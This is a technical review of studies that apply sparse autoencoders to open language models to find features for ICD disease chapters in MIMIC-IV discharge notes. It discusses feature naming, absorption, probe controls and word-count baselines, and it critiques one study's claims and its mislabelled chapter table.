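*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Its TopK dictionaries have about 32,000 to 128,000 features and allow 50 or 100 active features per token. The team trained them on its own general pretraining data, not on medical text. It added a small extra term to the loss to prevent features that never activate, and left out activation vectors of extreme length, which occurred mostly at the first token of a text.

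Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the Qwen dictionaries for their five Qwen-family models and Google's Gemma Scope 2, a JumpReLU collection, for their six Gemma models. The Qwen dictionaries have 16 or 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers. The Gemma dictionaries they use have 16,384 features, only about three times the 5,376 numbers in the largest Gemma model's activations, so each feature has to represent a wider range of content. In all but one Gemma model, the dictionaries also stopped giving finite values before the last layer.

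The medical models in the study had no released dictionaries, so the researchers used those of the general models that the medical models were derived from. These dictionaries could miss concepts that a model learned in medical training. To check this for one model, II-Medical-8B, the researchers trained a new dictionary on its activations, and it explained 97.4 percent of the variance in them.

### Giving features clinical names

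A trained dictionary contains thousands of numbered features without names. One way to name them is automatic description, in which a language model summarises what the passages that activate a feature have in common. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) also tests each description by having a language model use it to predict which passages in a set activate the feature. The F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, measures how good the predictions are.

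A high score shows that the description predicts when a feature activates, but not that the feature represents a clinical concept. O'Neill and colleagues list a "lapse feature" with an F1 score of 0.97. It activates on prolapse of the mitral valve in the heart and on prolapse of the uterus, which have little in common except the word. A feature for the word "often", from an earlier Gemma dictionary, scored 0.98. Simple word detectors are the easiest features to describe, so they tend to score higher.

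A feature's description can also be too narrow. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on the vectors that search systems use to match medical questions with documents. The question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" activated features described as "quality of life" (0.58), "kidney stones" (0.50), "kidney disease" (0.26) and "pandemic impact" (0.23). The question has nothing to do with a pandemic, so the last feature may respond to impacts of any kind, and its description may reflect only the passages given to the language model that wrote it.

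In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 features on two older, smaller clinical models, using 200,000 hospital notes. For each feature, a Gemini model read the ten passages that activated it most strongly, wrote a description and suggested search terms. The researchers looked up the terms in a database of ICD-10 codes and let Gemini choose only from the results, so that it could not invent a code. About half of the features received at least one code.

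Mu and Chen had a language model name the features three times. For 83 to 88 percent of features, all three runs agreed on whether the feature was related to a patient's risk of death. The model was consistent, but its three runs could share the same mistake, and Mu and Chen list the lack of a clinician's check as a limitation.

Clinicians would also disagree about what some features represent. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders* describes a hypothetical feature that activates on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", which one physician might name myocardial infarction and another unstable angina. Wu and colleagues showed a physician and a medical trainee five words in context, four that strongly activated a feature and one chosen at random, and asked them to pick out the random one. They succeeded for 49 percent of features from one type of SAE and 56 percent from another, compared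 with 44 percent for features from an untrained, random encoder and the 20 percent expected from guessing. With 100 features per method, the differences between 44, 49 and 56 percent could be partly chance.

### Combining features with hospital codes

Researchers can skip descriptions and match features directly to coded records. They run coded notes through the SAE, measure how well each feature separates notes with a diagnosis from notes without it, and keep the best features. This avoids the errors a language model makes when naming features, but it introduces errors from the codes. The method also always finds a match, because some of the 65,536 features will separate any two groups of notes by chance. Testing the chosen features on held-out patients reveals chance matches, but it doesn't reveal a feature that tracks a ward's template, because the held-out notes use the template too.

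The main method of Vaidyanathan and colleagues uses many features at once. For an ICD chapter C, they average the sparse codes of the notes inside the chapter, subtract the average of the notes outside it, and decode the difference:

v_C = W_dec (z̄_in − z̄_out)

Suppose the circulatory notes have average scores of 3 for troponin, 2 for blood-pressure medication and 4 for the hospital's letter template, and the other notes have 0.5, 1 and 4. The differences are 2.5, 1 and 0, so the template drops out. With the directions from the earlier example, the result is

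2.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.5, 2.6, 0.8)

This is an ordinary direction in the model's activation space, so researchers can project notes onto it or add it to the residual stream. It also comes with a list of its component features. Building the direction requires labels, even though the dictionary didn't, because researchers use the codes to choose which notes go into each average.

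Because the decoder is affine, v_C equals the mean reconstructed activation of notes inside the chapter minus that of notes outside it. The plain difference of means equals v_C plus the difference between the two groups' mean reconstruction errors, so the two directions should be close if the dictionary reconstructs the activations well. However, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that the SAE direction changed the models' answers more than the difference of means did.

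Part of the reason may be a feature-selection step that the equation omits. In describing one of their control experiments, they say that they combine only the features that best separate a chapter's notes, whereas the equation sums over the whole dictionary. Dropping weak features would move the direction further from the plain difference of means. The equation also applies the encoder to a note's averaged vector, although SAEs are trained on single-token vectors. A TopK dictionary then represents the whole note with at most 100 features, so a condition mentioned once may not appear in the code.

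### Is the use of coded notes new?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues list among their contributions the use of notes with expert-assigned codes as a labelled corpus for dictionary learning, and say no one had used these notes for interpretability before. They also say no earlier work on models' internal representations both tied features to expert diagnostic labels and tested those features causally. They do not cite *Beyond Label Attention*, which came close to doing both two years earlier.

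Wu and colleagues trained SAEs on a medical model with 110 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that assigns ICD codes to notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the same hospital database. To link features to codes, they removed one feature at a time from a token's vector,

x̃ = x − f_i h_i

where f_i is the feature's score and h_i its direction, and recorded which codes became less likely. Removing a feature for depression, for instance, should lower the probability of depressive disorders and leave wound infection alone. In practice, removing features was only slightly more precise than removing whole words. The researchers divided the fall in the most likely code's probability by the total change in all the other codes. The ratio was 0.326 when they removed the features of highlighted words and 0.316 when they removed the words themselves.

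Vaidyanathan and colleagues' claim to be first is therefore too broad, but their study does differ from *Beyond Label Attention*. The model in *Beyond Label Attention* had been trained to predict ICD codes, so it is less surprising that it has features linked to codes. That paper also connects features to the codes the model predicts, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare notes by the codes that human coders assigned. They study eleven models, most of them general-purpose and none built to assign codes. Mu and Chen had also matched features to ICD codes two months before Vaidyanathan and colleagues' study appeared, though they did so through descriptions written by a language model.

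### Dictionaries trained on clinical data

Most features in an SAE trained on general text represent general patterns. O'Neill and colleagues therefore trained SAEs only on medical text, about 195,000 examples with 50 million tokens, at layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance in the activations than Google's general SAEs with similar numbers of active features. The paper's examples of features from the medical SAEs include infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and hair cells in the ear, while its examples from the general SAE include "often", "get" and the articles "a" and "an".

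The comparison of descriptions used a medical dictionary with about 65,000 features and a general one with about 32,000, so size may explain part of the difference. The medical text was mostly exam questions, including 183,000 from medical entrance exams, so a dictionary for hospital notes would probably need to be trained on notes.

Other researchers have applied SAEs to models that process health records as sequences of coded events, such as laboratory results and prescriptions, instead of text. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that the features of one such model, trained on MIMIC-IV, were organised by how common things are, unlike the ICD, and that some single features matched known clinical syndromes. The researchers compared the features with held-out ICD-based disease labels,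 and used activation patching to check that features in earlier layers affected the later features built from them.

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) describes features that cut across diagnoses. One feature in the sixth layer of the record model responded to high troponin, a high white-cell count and electrolyte replacement. Another responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and the anaesthetic propofol, a combination typical of sedated patients on ventilators. In the input layer, by contrast, 46 percent of features each responded to a single type of event. Language models may also group patients in ways that the ICD does not, though neither study tested one. If they do, a search organised by ICD chapter will miss those groupings.

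### Objections to sparse autoencoders

Training an SAE again on the same data gives a different dictionary. Sainsbury and colleagues trained theirs with three random seeds, and only 21 percent of features recurred, counting features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They cite 30 percent for language models, from a 2025 study by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose. A single feature named "heart failure" may therefore be partly a product of one training run. Directions that combine many features should be more stable, since two dictionaries that both reconstruct the activations well must produce nearly the same sum, even if they divide it differently among features. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found similar chapter directions with two dictionaries.

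Another problem, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for circulatory disease and another for heart attacks. A heart attack is a circulatory disease, so both features should activate on a text about one. But the SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by adding the circulatory direction to the heart-attack feature and leaving the circulatory feature at zero. It then reconstructs the model's activations just as well with one active feature instead of two. The circulatory feature still responds to strokes and high blood pressure but not to heart attacks, so a monitor that used only this feature would miss heart attacks.

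O'Neill and colleagues describe absorption as specific features taking over part of a general one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the reverse, narrow concepts disappearing into broad features, and give this as a reason for studying whole ICD chapters. If O'Neill and colleagues are right, a single feature for a broad chapter is most at risk of absorption. The chapter formula limits the damage by adding the heart-attack feature back in. How often absorption affects clinical features is unknown. The standard benchmark measures it with features for the first letters of words, a test O'Neill and colleagues consider uninformative for a specialised field.

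Dictionaries are also incomplete. According to O'Neill and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but only about 60 percent of the boroughs had a feature in a dictionary of 34 million. The lack of a feature for a rare disease is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent the disease.

The objection with the most direct clinical evidence concerns prediction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, which found that probes on SAE features do worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. Sainsbury and colleagues made a similar comparison for predicting death from health records. They limited each patient's record to an early window, since later entries such as comfort-care orders reveal the outcome. The table shows the AUC for SAE features, raw activations, and a simple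 count of the events in the record.

| Records and window | SAE features | Raw activations | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, intensive care, 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU-CRD, intensive care, 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT, outpatients, one year of records | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The SAE features did worse than the raw activations on all three datasets and worse than counting events on two. The outpatient result is based on only 41 deaths. With complete records, the SAE features did better than the raw activations (0.997 against 0.975 on MIMIC-IV), but only because those records contained signs of approaching death. The SAE features are computed from the activations and leave out some of their information. The loss was severe for length of stay, which depends on many small quantities. On the outpatient data, the SAE features explained 13 percent of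 the variance in length of stay, and the raw activations explained 67 percent.

People use SAEs for interpretability as well as prediction. Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, trained a linear classifier on Gemma features of drug names to predict side effects, because they wanted inputs that a person could interpret. This argument depends on features being much easier to read than the original numbers, and the evidence for that in medicine is mixed. When Wu and colleagues treated each number in a vector as a feature, their medical experts found the odd word out 45 percent of the time, close to the 49 and 56 percent for SAE features. But the SAE did much better when the researchers took words such as "and" that the model had highlighted for a code, and checked whether the active features pointed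 to that code. The features did so in 91 percent of cases for the better SAE and 61 percent for the original numbers.

Named features also let researchers remove specific information. Mu and Chen subtracted the features that Gemini had consistently labelled as formatting or de-identification marks, then trained the rest of the model to predict death within 30 days of discharge. Compared with ordinary training, the AUC rose in five of eight set-ups, in one case from 0.832 to 0.858, and fell slightly in the other three. Subtracting an equal number of features related to mortality made predictions worse. Deleting the same kinds of marks from the text before training, without an SAE, gave an AUC of 0.855 in the set-up where subtraction gave 0.858, but did less well than the TopK SAE version in the other three combinations of model and layer.

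## Do open models hold a direction for each category of disease?

An SAE dictionary lists tens of thousands of directions, and researchers can use hospital codes to find which ones are associated with a diagnosis. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for 17 disease categories in eleven open-weight models. In every model, they found features that separate a category's notes from all other notes far better than chance, so broad disease categories are decodable in these models. It is less clear whether each category has its own direction, because they use "concept centre" for three different objects and their printed list of categories contains an error.

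### The notes, the labels and the models

All the notes come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 of its discharge summaries, covering 145,915 patients. A discharge summary describes why a patient came in, what happened during the stay and what the patient should do afterwards. The study used 8,617 of these summaries, or 2.6 percent, and only 4,334 of those for the five models with 27 billion parameters or more.

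Each note's label is the chapter of its primary diagnosis code. MIMIC-IV holds up to 39 diagnosis codes for one stay, and billing staff have little reason to put them in exact order of medical importance, so the first code is not always the patient's main problem. Unless Vaidyanathan and colleagues converted the newer codes, the study also includes no notes from 2016 to 2019. They describe their labels as ICD-9 codes, and according to *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, MIMIC-IV has ICD-9 codes for admissions from 2008 to 2015 and ICD-10 codes after that.

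Five of the models belong to the Qwen family. Three of these are base models, trained only to continue text: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-27B has further training to follow instructions, and II-Medical-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B with extra medical training. The other six are the base and instruction-following versions of Gemma 3 4B and 27B, and the medical models MedGemma 4B and 27B. The study includes no Llama model. The researchers give the smallest sizes among these models as 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. Both figures are too high, because *Qwen-Scope* lists Qwen3.5-9B with 32 layers and Qwen3-30B-A3B with vectors of 2,048 numbers.

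### Three objects with one name

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "concept centre" to mean a single feature, a group of ten features or a direction that combines many features, depending on the experiment.

| Object | How the researchers obtain it | What they test with it |
|---|---|---|
| Best single feature | Take the feature that best separates the chapter's notes from the rest | Separability at each layer |
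| Ten best features | Take the ten features with the highest AUC for the chapter | Which kinds of text activate them |
| Combined direction | Subtract the average feature scores of other notes from those of the chapter's notes, then decode the result | Agreement between two dictionaries, transfer to patients' questions, steering, and tracking while the model writes |

Results for the best single feature do not necessarily apply to the combined directions. In Qwen3-8B and II-Medical-8B, the AUC on held-out notes is 0.881, which is consistent with the results for the best single feature. For the combined directions, the researchers report an "in-corpus ceiling", which appears to be the directions' AUC on discharge summaries. It is 0.792 for Qwen3-8B, 0.691 for II-Medical-8B, and between 0.823 and 0.868 for the other three Qwen-family models. The two sets of figures may come from different layers,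 but the gap is large. An AUC of 0.691 means that in II-Medical-8B, a note from outside the chapter has a higher projection than a note from inside it about three times in ten.

It makes sense that the combined direction is a weaker detector than the single feature. The researchers choose the feature for how well it separates the notes, while the combined direction, like any difference of means, ignores how much notes of the same kind vary. However, they add the combined direction to the models' activations when they test whether the concept affects the answers.

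### How well one feature separates a chapter

At each layer, the researchers chose the feature that best separated a chapter's notes from the other notes in one half of the collection and measured its AUC on the other half. They compared the feature with their logistic probe, which uses the whole activation.

At the best layer, the single feature reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 across the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 across the Gemma models. The probe, averaged over the chapters, reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that one feature can represent most of what the probe finds, which holds for the best models but not for the worst. The lowest feature AUC, 0.70, is 0.20 above chance, about half the probe's margin of 0.40 to 0.43.

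Even a good result here is far from accurate coding. If a feature has an AUC of 0.88 and its scores follow bell curves of equal width for notes inside and outside the chapter, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5 percent of the other notes would catch about half of the chapter's notes. If the chapter made up 5 percent of all notes, about two-thirds of the flagged notes would be false positives.

Dictionary size may explain part of the difference between the two families. The Gemma dictionaries in the study are much smaller than the Qwen ones, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that fits a chapter closely. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also includes dictionaries with about 256,000 features for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, and with about a million for four layers of each model. Repeating the search with these would show whether the lower Gemma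 scores come from the models or from the smaller dictionaries.

### Why the scores are the same at every depth

The best feature's AUC is already high in the earliest layers and stays near that level through all the layers the dictionaries cover. Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a "consistent, reusable circuit" for each chapter that runs through the whole network.

A simpler explanation is that the features respond to the words in the notes. In the first layers, the vector at each token still mostly represents the word itself. Averaging these vectors over a note gives something close to a count of its words, and a note about a heart attack contains different words from a note about kidney stones. The summaries also include the section where the doctor names the discharge diagnosis. A feature could therefore separate the chapters before the model has done much computation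 on the text. Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so this information can reach the last layer even if no layer uses it.

The flat curve also connects scores from different features, because each layer has its own dictionary. High scores for a chapter's best features at layers 5 and 30 mean that a classifier could detect the chapter at either layer, but they do not establish that the same direction represents it at both.

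The toxic-language results in *Qwen-Scope* suggest that the flat curve is not simply a property of the dictionaries. *Qwen-Scope* selected the few features that activated most often on toxic English text and less often on clean text, then classified a new text as toxic if any of them activated. With the same family of dictionaries, this method reached an F1 score above 0.90 in Qwen3-8B, but the best results came from a fairly narrow band of middle-to-late layers. The scoring rule was different, so the comparison is loose, but the subject of a hospital note may be easier to identify from individual words than an insult is, which would explain why it is readable in such early layers.

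The curve is so flat that the position of its peak means little. Vaidyanathan and colleagues place the peak at roughly 15 percent of the depth of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 85 percent of the depth of the 8-billion one, and suggest that it moves with model size, but small differences in AUC between layers could produce the same pattern.

### Checks on the split

To find out how much of the best feature's score was due to chance matches, the researchers subtracted its AUC on held-out notes from its AUC on the notes used for the search. They call this difference "optimism."

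| Model and type of split | AUC on search notes | AUC on held-out notes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, split by note | 0.8862 | 0.8814 | 0.005 |
| II-Medical-8B, split by note | 0.8868 | 0.8810 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B, split by patient | 0.8854 | 0.8772 | 0.008 |

Splitting by patient, which keeps all of a person's notes in the same half, lowers the held-out AUC of Qwen3-8B by only 0.004 compared with splitting by note. The separability in that model therefore does not come mainly from features that recognise a patient's repeated history.

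However, the researchers describe the split inconsistently. In the method section, they say they split the notes by patient and removed repeat notes from the same patient. In the appendix, they split by patient only as an extra check on one model, and the other figures come from a split by note. That check covers 1,997 patients, far fewer than the 8,617 notes, so either many patients had several notes or the check used only part of the collection. The researchers also write that the optimism was negative in four of the five Qwen-family models, meaning that held-out notes gave the higher score, but this cannot be right if two of the five have the positive values in the table.

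Each figure in the table is a single value for all 17 chapters, so poor results in rare chapters might not show. The researchers count only 78 notes for congenital anomalies, which leaves about 39 in the held-out half, and about 20 for the largest models. With 20 notes from the chapter, an AUC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the true value could plausibly be between about 0.78 and 0.98.

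### A second dictionary

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the new dictionary they trained for II-Medical-8B to check whether the chapter directions depend on one particular dictionary. At layer 24, they computed each chapter's combined direction twice, once with the new dictionary and once with the one borrowed from Qwen3-8B. The cosine similarity between the two versions averaged 0.835 across chapters (an angle of about 33 degrees) and ranged from 0.784 to 0.865. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero.

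The agreement makes it unlikely that the directions are accidents of one training run. It is weaker evidence that they represent disease, because both versions come from the same model and the same labelled notes. If cardiac notes shared a ward template, both dictionaries would capture the template. Some agreement was also expected because both dictionaries reconstruct the same activations.

The test covers only the combined direction, so the best single feature for a chapter may have no close match in the new dictionary. It also doesn't include the cosine between directions for different chapters as a baseline. If the circulatory and respiratory directions had a cosine of 0.6 with each other, a cosine of 0.835 between two versions of the circulatory direction would be less impressive.

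### The printed list of chapters is wrong

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' table lists 17 chapters, each with a letter, a name, a range of codes and the number of notes. Entries A to E match the official chapters in the *ICD-9-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2011), the coding rules that the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) issued jointly with another US agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). From G onwards, each name is listed with the codes of the following chapter.

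| Letter | Name in the study | Codes in the study | Official chapter for those codes | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Nervous system | 320–389 | Nervous system and sense organs | 568 |
| G | Sense organs | 390–459 | Circulatory system | 89 |
| H | Circulatory system | 460–519 | Respiratory system | 1,000 |
| I | Respiratory system | 520–579 | Digestive system | 1,000 |
| J | Digestive system | 580–629 | Genitourinary system | 897 |
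| K | Genitourinary system | 630–679 | Pregnancy and childbirth | 734 |
| L | Pregnancy and childbirth | 680–709 | Skin | 124 |
| M | Skin | 710–739 | Musculoskeletal system | 203 |
| N | Musculoskeletal system | 740–759 | Congenital anomalies | 456 |
| O | Congenital anomalies | 760–779 | Perinatal conditions | 78 |
| P | Perinatal conditions | 780–799 | Symptoms and ill-defined conditions | 198 |
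| Q | Symptoms and ill-defined conditions | 800–999 | Injury and poisoning | 785 |

The shift starts where the researchers list sense organs as a separate chapter, although the official classification groups them with the nervous system. The extra name pushes every later one down a row, so the last official chapter, injury and poisoning, is left out. The counts are also wrong, because they add up to 9,217 notes, 600 more than the printed total of 8,617.

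The note counts fit the group names better than the printed codes. By name, circulatory and respiratory disease both reach the limit of 1,000 notes, and sense organs have 89. If the researchers sorted the notes by the printed codes instead, their groups are the 17 official chapters and only the names are wrong. But the circulatory chapter would then have only 89 notes, although heart disease and stroke are among the most common reasons adults are hospitalized. Congenital anomalies would have 456, although MIMIC-IV leaves out patients who were under 18 at their first visit. The 198 notes for perinatal conditions, which arise around birth, are odd in a database of adults under either explanation.

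The models' answers also suggest that the researchers sorted the notes by category name rather than by printed code. The researchers gave the models the same list of names and codes in a multiple-choice question about each note's main diagnosis. If they had marked the answers by the printed codes, a model that chose by name would have been wrong on almost every note from G to P. Based on the printed counts, its average probability for the correct letter could hardly have exceeded 0.5, but Qwen3.5-27B averaged 0.581.

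If the researchers sorted by name, they tested 16 official chapters, one of them split in two, and either left out injuries or filed them under symptoms. Elsewhere in the paper, they place fractures in an injury chapter, which is not on their list. The code in their supplementary material should show how they grouped the notes.

The models' activations still separate 17 groups of diagnoses, because the error cannot have produced this result. The AUC depends on which notes are in a group, not on the group's name, and putting notes in the wrong groups would normally make the groups harder to separate. It is unclear which disease category a single chapter's result describes, and whether the study tested injuries at all.

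The multiple-choice task, which the researchers used to measure the effect of steering, is more vulnerable to labeling errors. Option G paired the name "Sense Organs" with the codes for circulatory disease, so a model could reasonably have chosen G or H for a heart attack.

### What 17 broad chapters leave untested

Even a correctly named chapter is partly an administrative grouping. CMS and NCHS place fractures from weakened bone in the musculoskeletal chapter and fractures from accidents in the injury chapter. Diabetes is in the endocrine chapter, but diabetes that begins in pregnancy is in the pregnancy chapter. Influenza is in the respiratory chapter rather than the infectious disease chapter. A direction that separates endocrine notes from others may therefore not respond to every patient with diabetes, and a direction for pregnancy may respond to some of them.

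A feature can also score well on a chapter while missing one of its diseases, because the chapter's AUC is the average of its diseases' AUCs, weighted by their numbers of notes. If a feature separates 80 percent of circulatory notes from other notes with an AUC of 0.95 and does no better than guessing on the remaining 20 percent, which could all be strokes, the chapter's AUC is still 0.86. Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose whole chapters partly because they doubted that the models' representations could distinguish thousands of separate codes. Scoring the existing features on one diagnosis at a time would test that doubt without any new labels.

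Ignoring secondary diagnoses also makes the AUC hard to interpret. If a circulatory feature responds to the heart failure of a patient admitted with pneumonia, the response counts as a mistake, so the AUC may understate how well the feature detects heart disease. Researchers could test this by using the secondary codes in MIMIC-IV to compare pneumonia patients with and without heart failure.

Besides the 17 chapters, CMS and NCHS define V codes for reasons to seek care other than a current illness or injury. Some V codes are allowed only as the first code on a record, so a study that keeps only the primary code and the 17 chapters cannot categorize those stays.

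The study also includes notes from only one hospital. When applied to patients' questions, the directions kept 45 to 86 percent of their advantage over guessing, but this does not show how well they would work on notes from another hospital with its own templates.

The closest evidence for other languages comes from the Qwen team's toxicity test in *Qwen-Scope*. The team found toxicity features using English examples and applied them unchanged to other languages, including Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. The features still worked well in many languages, and better in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1.7-billion one. When the team searched for toxicity features separately in each language, the lists overlapped most for related languages, especially European ones, and much less for distant pairs. Disease features might transfer similarly, although hospital notes also contain local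 abbreviations and drug names that ordinary text in the same language does not.

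## Do the directions respond to the concept or only to the words?

A feature that separates circulatory notes from other notes with an AUC of 0.88 might only be detecting particular words. Notes about heart disease contain words such as "troponin" and "furosemide" (a drug that drains excess fluid), which rarely appear in notes about broken wrists, so a program that counted such words would also get a high AUC. But it would give similar scores to "the patient had a heart attack", "we found no sign of a heart attack" and "her father died of a heart attack". A direction that responds to the concept should distinguish these sentences.

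The AUC alone cannot show whether a direction responds to the disease or only to the words for it, because the two occur together in ordinary notes. To separate them, researchers use controls. They change the labels, the texts or the classifier to remove one possible explanation for the score, then check whether the score stays high.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can learn a task that has little to do with what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success comes from this ability. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model, to label each word with one of 45 grammatical categories. For a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random category, so "cat" might always count as a verb.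 A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its selectivity was 4.5. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task may therefore come from its greater ability to memorise. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes, although linear probes also memorise, as the 71.2 percent control score shows.

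The control also changed which layer looked best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer. Easy access to individual words could also explain why the disease features in Qwen and Gemma score as well in the earliest layers as in later ones.

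A control task with random labels can rule out memorising, but a probe that passes this test may still be detecting words rather than the concept. For example, a probe that detects heart disease by the word "troponin" would do poorly on the control task and so have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in concluding that a probe with high selectivity succeeds because the representation encodes the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task itself. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best solution is a lookup table and the task does not resemble natural language.

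For whole documents, many researchers use a simpler control, shuffling the labels among the training texts. Random labels don't help predict the labels of new notes, so a probe trained on them scores near chance on held-out notes whether the real probe relies on the concept or only on the words. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports this control beside others for a probe that sorts descriptions into ten emotions. The probe was 63.6 percent accurate and the shuffled-label version 10.6 percent, about the 10 percent expected from guessing. But a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 54.6 percent, and a probe on the model's initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 54.5 percent. Word frequencies alone were therefore enough for more than four-fifths of the probe's advantage over guessing.

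A stricter shuffled-label test shuffles labels only among texts that share a suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and retrained the probes. A probe that detected only position would have scored the same after the shuffle. All 50 original probes had a higher AUC than their counterparts trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For hospital notes, the equivalent would be shuffling diagnoses among notes from the same ward.

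### Word counts as a rival classifier

The most direct test for word detection is to train a classifier on word counts and compare it with the probe. The usual version is TF-IDF, which counts how often each word appears in a text and gives more weight to words that few texts contain. In the formula used by Huang, Osorio and Sy (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, the weight of a word w is

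idf(w) = log(n / df(w)) + 1

where n is the number of notes and df(w) the number that contain the word. If "troponin" appears in 100 of 1,000 notes, its weight is log(10) + 1, or 3.3, and a note that uses it four times scores 13.2 for that word. "Patient" appears in every note and has a weight of 1, so ten uses score only 10. A logistic classifier then learns which scores predict the label. It never sees the language model's activations, and it ignores word order except where researchers also count short phrases.

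Classifiers based on word counts do very well on some medical tasks. *Automated detection of altered mental status in emergency department clinical notes* reports an AUC of 0.975 for the best of these classifiers and 0.985 for the best neural network. One study covered by *A Systematic Literature Review of Automated ICD Coding and Classification Systems* (2021) tested a task closer to disease categories, assigning hospital notes to 19 broad groups of ICD codes. A neural network had a weighted F1 score of 0.682 to 0.701, compared with 0.662 to 0.682 for TF-IDF. At least for classifiers of that generation, identifying broad diagnostic groups depended mostly on vocabulary.

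The gap between word-based and activation-based methods depends on the concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. Its AUC was only 0.83 for classifying reviews as positive or negative, compared with 0.97 for a method based on activations, because phrases such as "not bad" mean something different from their separate words. Clinical notes are full of negated phrases, since doctors routinely write down what they have ruled out.

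Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not report a classifier based on word counts. They shuffled the chapter labels as a control for their steering experiments and their scores on patients' questions, but this control cannot show whether a direction responds only to words. Their logistic probe on the activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 in most models, but without a TF-IDF score for the same notes, we cannot tell how much of that comes from the model rather than from the words in the notes.

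The notes also contain the diagnosis. For the multiple-choice task on the same summaries, Vaidyanathan and colleagues kept every section, including "Discharge Diagnosis", and they describe no filtering for the feature search. *Improving ICD coding using Chapter based Named Entities and Attentional Models* (2024) found that section in 39,871 of 52,726 summaries (76 percent) in MIMIC-III, an older set of records from the same hospital. Classifiers trained on only that section and three others did as well as or better than classifiers trained on the full text. Huang and colleagues removed every mention of the class labels from their notes before training, because doctors write discharge summaries after making the diagnosis.

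### The firing test

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested specificity by changing the texts instead of the classifier. For each chapter, they took the ten features with the highest AUC and counted how many activated on five kinds of text: full discharge notes from the chapter, bare diagnoses such as "acute myocardial infarction", chapter titles such as "Diseases of the Circulatory System", full notes from the adjacent chapter in the ICD's order, and fifteen short sentences about geography, sports and food. On the chapter's own notes, they report an average of 10.0 active features in every Qwen-family model. The table gives the average out of ten for the other four kinds of text, but there is no chapter-title result for Qwen3-8B.

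| Model | Non-clinical sentences | Adjacent chapter's notes | Chapter title | Bare diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.6 | – | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.000 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.008 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.016 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| II-Medical-8B | 0.004 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The Gemma models followed the same pattern, although the researchers give no figures for them. The researchers conclude that the features respond to the clinical narrative rather than to an isolated disease name, distinguish neighbouring categories, and stay inactive outside medicine.

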